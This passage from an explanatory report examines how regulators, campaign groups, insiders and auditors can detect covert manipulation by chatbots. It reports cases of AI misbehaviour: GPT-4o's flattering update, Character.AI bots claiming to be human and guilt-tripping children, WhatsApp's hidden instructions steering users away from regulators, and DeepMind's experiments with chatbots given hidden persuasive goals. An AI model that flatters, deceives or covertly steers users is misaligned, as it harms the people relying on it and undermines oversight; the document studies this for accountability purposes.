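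Campaign groups can have a large effect. By its own estimate, noyb's cases produced €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in GDPR fines that authorities imposed between 2018 and 2023, or almost 40%. Almost €1.6 billion of that, more than a third of all GDPR fines in the period, came from its two biggest cases against Meta, although an authority might eventually have fined Meta anyway.

It could choose those cases well partly because it could see what the company was doing, as with Facebook's new terms, but its lawyers can't see a bookshop's system prompt.

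Groups sometimes act over practices that most people never notice. In the Netherlands, a foundation sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce on behalf of 10 million internet users, alleging that the companies tracked them and auctioned access to their profiles to advertisers without valid consent. Few of those users could have described the auctions, but the alleged tracking relied on cookies, small files that websites store on users' own devices, where a technically skilled person can find them.

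The law also has a gap where an algorithm decides whom to steer. Suppose the bookshop's system infers from people's messages that some customers are lonely and buy more when flattered. These customers have never met, don't know they belong to a group, and may leave it whenever the system revises its estimate. The AI Act mentions harm to "groups of persons" but gives such groups no procedure of their own for claiming compensation. The GDPR protects identifiable people, and the directive on representative actions protects consumers. A self-employed person who uses a chatbot anonymously for work could fall outside both.

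An order to stop the practice would still help the lonely customer, because it would help everyone. Compensation is harder to get, since these laws generally require people to come forward or show that they belong to the affected group. She could hardly do either without knowing how the system had classified her.

This gap is probably a minor problem for the bookshop. Its customers are consumers, and most give their names when they pay. A consumer group would have the right to sue on their behalf, but it would first need a reason to suspect this shop.

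### People who work for the company

An employee may have read or written the instruction to promote certain novels. At the end of November 2025, the European Commission launched a reporting tool for people with a professional connection to a company that provides a general-purpose AI model or an AI system under the AI Office's supervision. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as examples.

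According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. An employee could therefore send the AI Office the system prompt. The office is to confirm receipt within seven working days and say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, according to the law journal eucrim. It should report back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

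The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people from retaliation for reporting, but it has covered reports about the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. Anyone who used the EU's AI Act whistleblower tool in its first eight months had to rely mainly on confidentiality for protection.

An insider's report could be more useful than thousands of customer complaints, because it can show what the company intended. But the tool doesn't cover every insider. For example, an employee of an independent bookshop whose chatbot runs on another company's model would have to report to a national authority instead.

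Anonymity also protects a leaker less when few people know the secret. If three people have seen the system prompt and one leaks it, the employer has a short list of suspects. A company that wanted to hide covert steering could tell only a few people, which would also reduce the chance that anyone objects.

The people in that group may see nothing to report. Someone who writes advertising copy all day could see the instruction "Recommend these titles warmly" as ordinary marketing. Hospital staff also often failed to recognise an injury as harm. In other cases there is no instruction to leak, for example when a chatbot has learned from users' ratings to please them.

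### Hidden instructions in WhatsApp's help pages

In October 2026, outsiders did read a company's instructions to its chatbot. Redact, which sells software for deleting personal data, noticed text in the code of WhatsApp's help pages that never appeared on screen. A label near this text contained the letters LLM, for large language model, according to *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026). Redact then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them.

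The magazine WIRED reported the discovery. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, told the magazine that the blocks were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had made them appear in the pages. Redact's founder describes the two most troubling in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026). The first concerned people who could not delete their accounts because they had lost their phone or number. The chatbot was told to explain that WhatsApp would delete an inactive account after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The instruction continued: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority."

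The second applied once a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. From then on, the chatbot was not to cite privacy laws such as the GDPR, even if the user brought them up. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells users they may complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission.

These instructions can discourage complaints in a way that the bookshop's do not. A person locked out of her account knows that something is wrong and is already looking for help. If the chatbot steers her away from the regulator, she is less likely to take the fourth step in the chain, making a complaint. A company could use a chatbot this way to reduce complaints about anything, including faults that have nothing to do with AI.

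Nobody outside WhatsApp knows whether that happened. Redact read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026). WhatsApp told WIRED that it did not want its support chatbots to offer legal advice. That reasonably explains much of the second instruction, but it explains the first less well, because telling someone which office handles complaints is hardly legal advice. Most of the other blocks were harmless, and a few protected users, for example by telling the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age.

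WhatsApp removed all 102 blocks between 15 and 18 October, before Redact published its findings on the 19th. That is far quicker than any GDPR procedure. Redact's discovery is good evidence that one curious outsider can be enough, but it depended on a mistake by WhatsApp. If the instructions had stayed on the company's servers, Redact could not have read them, and a locked-out user would have received polite advice to wait.

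### Users who compare notes

Ordinary users can also react to a fault that a company's tests missed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated chatbot was sycophantic, meaning eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

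OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the company approved the update, automated tests found no serious problem and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and put more trust in the users' approval, which it later called the wrong decision. It also thinks that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have helped cause the sycophancy.

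*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained after the release that the chatbot had become fawning. AI experts and former executives also expressed concern, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI attributes the decision to two days of monitoring, in which user feedback was one of several signals, so the public reaction was probably not the only cause. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

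Approval ratings and complaints had conflicted, and the complaints were right. This may be partly because ratings are averaged. If most people enjoy a little extra praise, the average stays high even when the chatbot encourages someone to do something dangerous. A complaint that quotes the dangerous reply lets other people judge it, and they may recognise the same behaviour in their own conversations.

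In the experiment with the barking dog, participants flagged only 4% of flattering messages. Users did complain about GPT-4o's flattery, probably both because it was unusually blatant and because its hundreds of millions of users included enough people who noticed to make up for those who didn't. Defenders of complaints would predict the second explanation.

But this fault was easy to catch. It appeared within two days, so people could remember how ChatGPT had behaved the week before. It also affected many users at once, and anybody could see it in the text of a reply. If a company made its chatbot a little more flattering every month for a year, users would have no clear earlier version to compare it with. The bookshop's customers have no earlier version of their conversation to compare.

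Researchers had described this kind of discovery before chatbots were common. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses its title as a term for users detecting and investigating harmful behaviour in the systems they use. One of its cases began when a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's software cropped the colleague out of the preview. Other users uploaded their own pictures to test the software and built on each other's results. Twitter had said it tested the software for bias before using it.

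Shen and colleagues give two main reasons why formal tests miss such problems. People use a system in ways its makers did not expect, and the testers may lack the experience to recognise a harm. The paper cites a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches, a mistake that people who worship there would see immediately.

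The cases show what users can find, but not how often they succeed, because the researchers chose cases in which somebody had noticed a possible problem. The Twitter users could also all upload the same picture and expect the same crop, an advantage that chatbot users usually lack. A chatbot that asks about a reader's tastes is supposed to give different people different answers, so two customers who compare their recommendations can't tell whether the chatbot is matching their tastes or steering them.

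Another case suggests who might notice instead. Small business owners who used the review site Yelp worked together to investigate whether its software treated businesses worse if they did not advertise there. They had money at stake, and each could see what had happened to the reviews of her own business. The equivalent in the bookshop would be a publisher whose novels the chatbot describes briefly and flatly. A publisher sees its sales to all the shop's customers, so a sudden fall might make it suspicious even if every buyer was content. It would have to rule out other explanations, such as a dull catalogue, but the lost sales give it a reason to investigate.

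### How a court dealt with secret surveillance

Judges have faced a similar problem with people who suspect the state of secretly listening to their calls. The European Court of Human Rights normally considers whether an applicant is a victim of the violation she alleges. Someone under surveillance can't show that she is a victim if the surveillance stays secret. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the court accepted that the mere existence of secret measures, or of a law allowing them, could make someone a victim under certain conditions.

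Later cases took two different approaches to those conditions. The European Court of Human Rights reviewed both in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, a 2015 judgment about the secret interception of mobile phone calls, and set out a single test. According to *Terrorism Surveillance measures*, a summary by the court's staff, the court considers whether the law allows surveillance of people like the applicant and whether her country offers an effective remedy. If there is no effective remedy, she does not have to show that she was at any risk, but if there is one, she must show that her situation potentially exposes her to surveillance.

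Since Zakharov did not have to prove that anyone had intercepted his calls, the court could examine the system instead. In such cases it looks at who authorises surveillance, how long it may last, what officials do with the material, who supervises them, and whether people learn of the surveillance afterwards and can challenge it. The judges unanimously found that Russia's system violated the right to privacy, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *Secret surveillance in Russia violates the right to privacy* reports. The court has since applied the test to Bulgaria and Poland.

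In *Klass*, the European Court of Human Rights recognised that secrecy makes it difficult or impossible for people to seek a remedy themselves while surveillance continues. Independent oversight may be enough while the measures remain secret, but once they become known, people must have access to a remedy within a reasonable time.

Lawmakers could apply this approach to chatbots. If no independent body was checking a chatbot, a user could complain without showing that it had steered her. The authority would examine the company's safeguards, such as who can change the system prompt and who approves paid promotion. If credible outside checks existed, the user would need a more specific reason for suspicion. This would give companies an incentive to accept such checks.

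The comparison has limits. The court's cases are against states, although it has also held that states must protect people from some private monitoring, such as an employer reading an employee's messages. Applicants in the surveillance cases could point to legislation that permitted interception, but no law would show that a bookshop is steering its customers. The nearest equivalent is the operator's ability to write a system prompt, which nearly every chatbot allows. If that were enough to justify a complaint, millions of people could complain about almost any company.

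One complaint per company would be enough, because the safeguards are the same for every user, and the authority could set other complaints about that company aside. But if any user can start an examination without evidence of harm, the complaint is a formality. The authority would in effect be carrying out an inspection, so it might as well choose the companies itself.

### What can an outsider prove?

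Under the present rules, someone who complains on behalf of others still has to describe the infringement, and covert steering leaves little to describe. Suppose an authority thinks there is a 10% chance that the bookshop's chatbot is secretly promoting certain titles. It then learns that one customer bought a sponsored book. The experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that such a purchase is about 2.3 times as likely with a persuasive chatbot as with a neutral one. The purchase therefore raises the authority's estimate from 10% to only about 20%, and this assumes that the authority knows which books were sponsored.

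Collecting more stories would be of limited use. If a campaign group appeals for customers who feel misled, most replies will come from people who bought a promoted book and regretted it. A neutral chatbot with enough customers could produce the same stories. To tell a biased chatbot from a neutral one, the group would need to know how often all customers chose promoted books, and only the shop has that figure.

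Testing the chatbot directly is also difficult if it treats people differently. A chatbot that flatters only customers it classifies as lonely may give balanced advice to a cheerful volunteer from a consumer group, who could then truthfully report that she found nothing wrong.

Even an outsider who finds something may be unable to show it later. A record of WhatsApp's hidden instructions remains after their removal because they had appeared on public web pages. Both Redact and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, saved copies. A system prompt normally leaves no public copy, so once a company changes it, the old version may exist only in whatever records the company has kept.

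## Does responsive regulation work when violations stay hidden?

Once an authority has learned of a violation, it must decide how harshly to treat the company. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) recommends starting with persuasion and moving to harsher measures only if the company fails to comply. Governments and regulators around the world have since adopted this approach. There are good reasons for it, but it works only if the regulator can see what the company is doing.

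### From persuasion to losing a licence

When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote their book, many scholars thought companies obeyed the law only under threat of tough sanctions, while most regulators preferred gentle persuasion. The book asks when to use each. Its best-known idea is the enforcement pyramid, a series of steps that a regulator climbs if a company keeps resisting. In the book's main example, the steps are persuasion, a warning letter, a fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally its permanent loss. Most cases should end at the wide bottom and very few at the top.

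The simplest reason for starting at the bottom is that persuasion takes fewer resources than punishment. Mine inspectors who prosecute everybody will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment also encourages companies to look for loopholes, which regulators then try to close with ever more detailed rules. Chatbot technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and Ayres and Braithwaite think regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion in such cases.

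They also argue that harsh treatment can destroy goodwill. Braithwaite and his colleagues watched inspections of nursing homes in Australia and the United States and found that commercial homes often agreed to expensive improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Managers said they agreed because the law required it, or because the inspector was right about what the residents needed. An inspector who treats such a manager as a cheat may turn her into an opponent.

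But some companies will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience at the US price control office during the Second World War. He thought 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey as long as the 5% faced a credible threat of punishment.

A single drastic sanction doesn't provide that threat. If a regulator can only take a television station off the air, the station knows that this will almost never happen. A regulator with several sanctions of increasing severity can always take a believable next step. Ayres and Braithwaite expect that the more severe the final sanction, the less often the regulator will need to go beyond persuasion. A study of 96 Australian regulators identified a group with enormous powers that they hardly ever used, but the data were not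 enough to tell whether those regulators achieved better results.

### A third party at the table

Friendly, repeated contact between a regulator and a company can also lead to favouritism or corruption. As a remedy, Ayres and Braithwaite propose "tripartism", which makes a public interest group a full participant in enforcement. The group can see all the regulator's information, join negotiations with the company, and sue or prosecute with the same right as the regulator. Other groups can compete for its place if it becomes too close to the company.

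Their simplest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative accompanies the inspector, attends the meeting at the end of the visit and receives the report. If the inspector fails to act on a dangerous machine, the representative can take the case further. Most Australian states had recently introduced similar reforms.

For the bookshop, a consumer group could take the union's place. It would have more power than the campaign groups that now bring complaints from outside, because it could read whatever the authority had obtained. But it would have no right to see the shop's system prompt if the authority had never asked for it. The shop's customers can't see the prompt the way workers can see the machine. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that tripartism fails when the weaker party has no source of information.

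### What if the regulator can't see the violation?

Part of the case for responsive regulation comes from a game devised by the political scientist John Scholz. Each year, a factory either makes a real effort to reduce its sulphur pollution or evades the rules. The regulator either cooperates, by overlooking technical breaches, or enforces the rules strictly. Ayres and Braithwaite reproduce his illustrative figures for the factory's annual costs and the sulphur it keeps out of the air:

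| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Factory makes a real effort | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Factory evades the rules | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

The regulator and the factory both do better by cooperating than by fighting, but each can gain in the short run by taking advantage of the other. Scholz's solution is "tit for tat", in which the regulator cooperates at first, becomes strict after the factory evades the rules, and cooperates again once the factory complies.

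Tit for tat requires the regulator to know what the factory did last year. Over ten years, Scholz's figures give these totals:

| Factory's conduct | Factory's total cost | Sulphur removed |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a real effort every year | $20 million | 1,000 tons |
| Evades every year, and the regulator notices after the first year | $28 million | 725 tons |
| Evades every year, and the regulator never notices | $10 million | 500 tons |

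Evasion is the factory's most expensive choice if the regulator notices it, but the cheapest if the regulator doesn't and keeps rewarding the factory for cooperation that isn't taking place. In that case, the public would be better off with a regulator that was strict from the start, since even an evading factory would remove 750 tons under strict enforcement. In Scholz's game, a cooperative regulator also monitors less, so it is less likely to discover the evasion.

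If nobody complains about a chatbot company that covertly steers its users, the authority has no reason to send even a warning letter, and the company could stay at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid alongside companies that obey the law.

Ayres and Braithwaite's partial answer is that friendly inspectors find out more. Safety directors at coal mines would take an inspector aside, describe a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix, and point to the files that proved it. Inspectors rarely left nursing homes without a useful tip from staff. People gave these tips partly because they thought it was right and partly because they feared punishment themselves, so the threat of sanctions still mattered.

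That is a good argument for persuasion when the regulator visits companies. The Australian nursing home inspectors returned every year or two, whether or not anyone had complained. But an authority that waits for complaints may never meet the employee who could tell it about the system prompt.

### Detection as a separate task

In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) give detection a much larger role. They divide enforcement into five tasks: detecting bad conduct, developing tools to deal with it, applying them, assessing whether they work, and changing them if they don't. They write that undetected conduct "cannot be dealt with by a tit for tat or any other strategy".

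One of their examples is sea fishing in England. Boats move around and can land their catch in many places, and inspectors can check only a small proportion of them. The authorities therefore relied heavily on fishermen to report their own catches, and under-reporting was widespread. The UK's National Audit Office concluded that the number of undetected violations was "impossible to determine". Without that number, the regulator couldn't tell whether its enforcement was working.

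Harsher punishment might not have removed one cause of the under-reporting. To stay within their quotas, fishermen sometimes had to throw dead fish back into the sea, which struck them as unnatural. Baldwin and Black thought this made them more likely to land the fish secretly. A chatbot company's staff might likewise see a manipulative instruction as ordinary marketing. Regulators need to know how a company's staff understand a rule before relying on the company to report breaches of it.

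Baldwin and Black see much the same advantages in complaint-driven enforcement that McCubbins and Schwartz saw in fire-alarm oversight. But Baldwin and Black warn that what people complain about may be random or short-lived, that the most serious risks may get no attention, and that the regulator does little to prevent harm.

Other critics whom Baldwin and Black discuss raise problems that hidden violations make worse:

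- **John Mendeloff** argued that the value of a responsive approach depends on circumstances, including how easily a regulator can observe violations, how many companies it oversees and what penalties it can impose.
- **Karen Yeung** objected that the regulator's response depends on how cooperative a company is instead of how much harm it has done. A company that steered millions of people but apologised politely to the one who complained might get off lightly.
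- **Neil Gunningham, Peter Grabosky and Darren Sinclair** wanted regulators to consider more than increasingly severe punishments. Products could be screened before release, for example, and trade associations could do some of the enforcement.

Braithwaite's web page *Responsive regulation* lists later studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime. This evidence is most useful for violations that researchers can measure. A study that counts only the violations regulators found can't show whether companies became more honest or better at hiding violations.

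### When does breaking the law pay?

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic arithmetic of deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain, G, is larger than the penalty, F, multiplied by the probability, p, of having to pay it:

G > p × F.

Suppose a company has an annual turnover of €10 billion and can gain €50 million by covertly steering its users. The AI Act's maximum fine for banned manipulation is 7% of turnover, or €700 million. That fine deters the company only if the probability of receiving it is above 50/700, or about 7.1%.

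The company may reasonably expect to pay less than the maximum. The next table uses the sizes of some real fines for comparison, although authorities imposed them on other companies under the GDPR:

| Fine the company expects | Probability needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| €700 million, the maximum in this example | 7.1% |
| €530 million, like TikTok's in Ireland | 9.4% |
| €210 million, like Meta's over Facebook | 23.8% |
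| €50 million | 100% |
| €15 million, like OpenAI's annulled fine in Italy | Even certainty is not enough |

The probability in this calculation is the chance that an authority both detects the violation and fines the company for it. If the authority fines half of the violations it detects, it must detect at least 14.3% of all such violations, even if every fine is the maximum. If it detects none, no fine is large enough.

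Delay also makes deterrence harder. The case against Facebook took four and a half years. If the company kept steering its users for that long and gained €50 million a year, it would make €225 million. The probability of the maximum fine would then have to be above 32% to deter it.

In *Making Things Stick*, a survey of research on environmental enforcement, Heyes (1998) names three things that make a regulator's job harder: poor information, limits on penalties and companies' efforts to evade detection. All three apply here, because the authority can't see most conversations, the law caps the fine, and the company can change its system prompt when an investigation begins.

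Regulators can sometimes deter companies by seeming more powerful than they are. Ayres and Braithwaite describe British water pollution inspectors who presented prosecution as inevitable and terrible, although the courts usually imposed tiny fines. A chatbot company is harder to bluff about the chance of being caught, because it can count its complaints and read its users' ratings. It may know better than the regulator how few people notice anything wrong.

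Companies also obey the law for reasons this arithmetic leaves out. Braithwaite and the legal scholar Brent Fisse interviewed executives at large companies that had been through scandals. The scandals had rarely done much financial damage, but the executives cared deeply about their own and their companies' reputations. If the company in the example expected a €50 million fine and valued the damage to its reputation at €200 million, a 20% chance of exposure would be enough to deter it.

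But reputation, like a fine, protects users only if somebody might find out about a violation, while professional ethics can work even when nobody will. Braithwaite found a pharmaceutical company that kept fairly high standards in a developing country with effectively no drug regulation. One of its top executives said that she and her staff were motivated more by improving people's health than by fear of sanctions. An engineer at a chatbot company might likewise refuse to write a manipulative instruction. A regulator can encourage such people, but it can't assume that every company employs them or listens to them.

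### Settling complaints

Data protection authorities have their own version of the pyramid. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has powers that correspond fairly closely to the steps in Ayres and Braithwaite's example:

| Ayres and Braithwaite's example | Nearest step in Irish data protection |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Explaining the law, amicable resolution |
| Warning letter | Advice, a warning letter or a reprimand |
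| Fine | Fine under the GDPR |
| Criminal prosecution | Prosecution for some electronic marketing offences |
| Suspension of a licence | Order to suspend particular uses of data |
| Permanent loss of a licence | Ban on particular uses of data, since companies need no general licence |

Most cross-border complaints to the Irish authority end in amicable resolution, also called amicable settlement. The EDPB's *Guidelines 06/2022 on the practical implementation of amicable settlements* (2022) describe it as a way to get people their rights sooner and make companies comply. The authority's involvement also helps people who are in a weaker position than the company.

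Persuasion often works well with small organisations. In 2025, Data Protection Commission staff made 13 visits to organisations that had ignored requests or complaints, including restaurants, a doctor's surgery and a solicitor's office. Some had closed down, and in other cases the owner cooperated once staff explained the law. A fine would have been slower and probably no more effective.

Baldwin and Black also caution that punishment may lead companies to stop sharing information. When England's environment department brought prosecutions under vague rules protecting uncultivated land, it lost the cooperation of the National Farmers Union and found it harder to advise farmers. An authority that knows little about chatbots has reason to avoid the same mistake.

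But as the Vienna reader's case showed, a settlement can leave a company's other customers unprotected. In its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2022) for one complaint, the Data Protection Commission noted that "the object of the complaint no longer exists" and treated the complaint as withdrawn. That is reasonable if the only problem was one person's missing file, but the Commission then makes no decision on whether the company broke the law.

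Settling complaints without a finding also weakens the enforcement pyramid, because a regulator needs to remember how a company behaved last time. Ayres and Braithwaite quote the political maxim "Forgive but never forget" to make this point. In Ireland, a reprimand stays on record, and the authority takes it into account when considering tougher measures later. A settlement without a finding gives the authority much less to rely on, so a company could settle one complaint after another and look like a first offender each time.

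Access Now (2022), a digital rights group, pointed to another uncertainty in cross-border cases. When a complaint is rejected or dismissed, the authority that received it must adopt the final decision, but the EDPB said this rule does not necessarily apply to amicable settlements. Someone who regrets settling may therefore have no decision from her own country's authority to challenge.

The EDPB's guidelines are also meant to protect people other than the complainant. They suggest that authorities consider settling when a case affects few people, the violation was accidental, its effects were not serious and nothing suggests a systemic failure. In one example, a website demands a passport before it will delete a user's account. The authority settles the user's complaint by getting the site to drop the demand and delete the account, but it also opens an own-initiative inquiry into the site's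 general policy. The complainant doesn't have to wait for the inquiry, and other users may still benefit from it.

This works because the demand for a passport is visible and probably applies to everyone. Suppose instead that a bookshop customer complains that the chatbot used her data unfairly to sell her a novel. The case seems to the authority to involve one person, one book and perhaps a misunderstanding, so it appears to meet all the conditions for a settlement. The shop refunds her €15 and the authority closes the file.

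If the shop gained €5 from each of 10 million customers, it made €50 million. Refunding all 2,000 complainants in the earlier estimate would cost it €30,000, or 0.06% of that gain, so it could settle every complaint and keep almost all the money. An authority could reduce this risk by counting settlements by company and subject, and by asking the company, before closing a file, whether the same instruction applied to other customers.

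### Making concealment the offence

Hidden violations don't justify abandoning persuasion and punishing every company that regulators suspect. If regulators can't tell which chatbots are manipulative, harsher sanctions will fall mostly on companies whose faults are easy to see. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest a better course, which is to use the money that persuasion saves to monitor more companies. An authority that settles a thousand simple access requests, for example, could spend the time it saves on companies that nobody has complained about.

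The regulator should randomly choose some of the companies it inspects. Baldwin and Black warn that regulators who concentrate on known risks tend to miss new ones, and they suggest adding random inspections. These could reach a company whose users are all satisfied.

An authority could also base each step up the pyramid on conduct it can see. An official may not know whether a chatbot is steering its users, but she knows whether the company has answered her questions and shown her the system prompt. If it refuses, she can move from a reminder to a warning and then to a penalty without first proving manipulation. The AI Office's power to impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate would suit this approach.

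Ayres and Braithwaite also propose "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the government approves them, and public officials step in if the company doesn't enforce them. A chatbot company might promise to label all paid promotion and to let only named managers approve changes to the system prompt. An inspector could check whether the company had kept these promises, which is easier than proving that a particular conversation distorted someone's judgement.

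Persuasion would remain the right response to a company that discovers a problem, reports it and corrects it. For example, a company might find that its chatbot has learned from users' ratings to flatter lonely people. If the company expects a heavy fine for reporting this, it has a reason to keep quiet, so the authority should treat it more leniently than a company that hides the same problem. But leniency gives a company that cares only about money little reason to come forward unless it thinks the authority might otherwise find out.

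## Can audits find manipulation without a complaint?

An audit is a planned examination of a system or company that needs no complaint to start it. An auditor can pose as a customer, test a chatbot on prepared scenarios, or go into the company to read documents and question staff. Each method answers different questions about the bookshop:

| Question | Posing as a customer | Prepared scenarios | Inspecting the company |
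|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot praise some novels more than others? | Yes, over many conversations | Yes, if the auditor has the shop's system prompt | Yes |
| Did the shop tell it to? | No | No | Yes, if a record survives |
| Does this change what people buy? | No | Yes, if real people take part | Perhaps, from sales figures |
| Does it treat lonely customers differently? | Only if a tester seems lonely | Only if a scenario includes such a customer | Perhaps, from stored conversations |

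### Posing as a customer

Chatbot testers work much like the people who pose as homeseekers to test landlords. They open an account for an invented person, hold conversations and check the replies against a list of harms. Since they know what to look for, it matters less that ordinary users rarely notice these harms.

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes a test of Character.AI by two campaign groups. Adult researchers opened accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15 and chose ten chatbots likely to appeal to each child. They talked to every chatbot for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age in the first five. They then dropped the chatbots that gave only perfunctory replies and talked to the other 26 for another 30 to 60 minutes each.

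In about 50 hours, the researchers logged 669 harmful replies and classed 173 of them as emotional manipulation and addiction. Some chatbots insisted they were real people, demanded more of the child's time or claimed to have felt abandoned while she was away. A lonely child might enjoy hearing that a favourite character had missed her, so she would be unlikely to complain.

These numbers don't measure how common such replies are. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, and they counted harmful replies without giving the total. They also used only child accounts, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbots treated children differently from adults.

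Other tests have looked at dangerous advice, which overlaps only partly with manipulation. Researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as three 13-year-olds and gave ChatGPT 20 prepared prompts in each role (Vilcarino, *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*, 2025). They also repeated their questions on a larger scale and classed more than half of 1,200 replies as dangerous (PBS, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, 2025). A chatbot that explains how to hide an eating disorder is doing harm, but it may be giving the user what she asked for rather than manipulating her.

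Short tests can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), chatbots often responded well to a single clear message about mental health but did much worse in long conversations. Similarly, when testers from the Consumer Federation of America posed as a user taking antidepressants, two of the chatbot characters eventually supported the user in coming off the medication and provided a personal plan for doing so.

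### Checking a company's promises

Testing a chatbot is easier when the company has said how it should behave. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections, and said the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports a test of these promises. The institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, gave ChatGPT 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects on teenagers' accounts, once before the launch and again after it.

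Most of the answers were effectively the same. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT answered both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the tester described a risk from another person, such as an aggressive brother, but rarely did so when the possible problem was her attachment to ChatGPT. This difference suggests a pattern that a user would be unlikely to notice in a single conversation.

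The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new settings. It also did not measure how well its testers agreed when scoring replies. But these weaknesses matter less for the simpler question of whether, after the launch, the chatbot behaved as OpenAI had promised.

In another part of the test, the results seemed to depend on an account's history. ChatGPT can alert a parent when a teenager discusses suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The testers discussed these subjects explicitly on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's and received no alerts, but they received four on accounts they had used for weeks. OpenAI said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the new accounts had been linked for longer. The institute concluded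 that the alerts probably depend on past conversations. A chatbot that adapts to its users could likewise manipulate someone who has used it for months but behave differently on a tester's new account.

Testers who use invented identities also risk losing their accounts or facing legal action under companies' terms of service, according to Torney (2025), who was answering questions from the US Senate for Common Sense Media. He wanted companies to add explicit exceptions to those terms for good-faith safety research. An authority with the power to order access would face less of this risk.

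A hundred testers could all ask the bookshop's chatbot for a novel and find that it kept recommending the same ten. A publisher might have paid to promote those books, or they might be bestsellers, and the testers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

### Prepared scenarios

Evaluators can test a chatbot without waiting for a customer to use it. They write scenarios, collect the chatbot's replies and have people or another language model score them. A computer can do most of this, so one team can compare many models.

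Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that DarkBench, a well-known test of this kind, found manipulative patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models, including flattery and favouring particular brands. This figure doesn't show how common manipulation is in ordinary use, because the prompts were written to draw it out. Each test also scores only a single reply, a limitation that *CogManip* (2026) criticises in most safety tests. The paper adds that newer tests with longer conversations still cover too few manipulation strategies.

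Researchers can test longer conversations cheaply by having a language model play the user. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) turned 106 scenarios, including unhealthy reliance on the chatbot, into 983 versions of a conversation and then ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. About half of the conversations used an added system prompt for teenage users, which told the chatbot to avoid emotional dependence, among other things. The researchers could therefore compare the same chatbot with and without that prompt, which testers using an ordinary account can't do.

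But a simulated user can't be persuaded to buy a book or change its view of a law, so evaluators need human participants to find out whether a chatbot influences people.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro. Participants rated their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and rated their opinion again. The researchers then invited them to act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

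The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first read cards that favoured one side. The second talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative tactics. The third talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone.

In the policy experiments, a language model searched the chatbots' replies for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the chatbot with only a hidden goal. Yet the two chatbots did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour, and both generally influenced people more than the cards did.

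An auditor who counted guilt trips and false promises would therefore have judged the second chatbot much safer, although it moved people about as much. Some tactics may even backfire, since participants whose chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards its goal. This is only a correlation, and a chatbot might use guilt more when someone is already resisting. Still, the finding is a good reason for auditors to measure a chatbot's effect on people as well as its wording.

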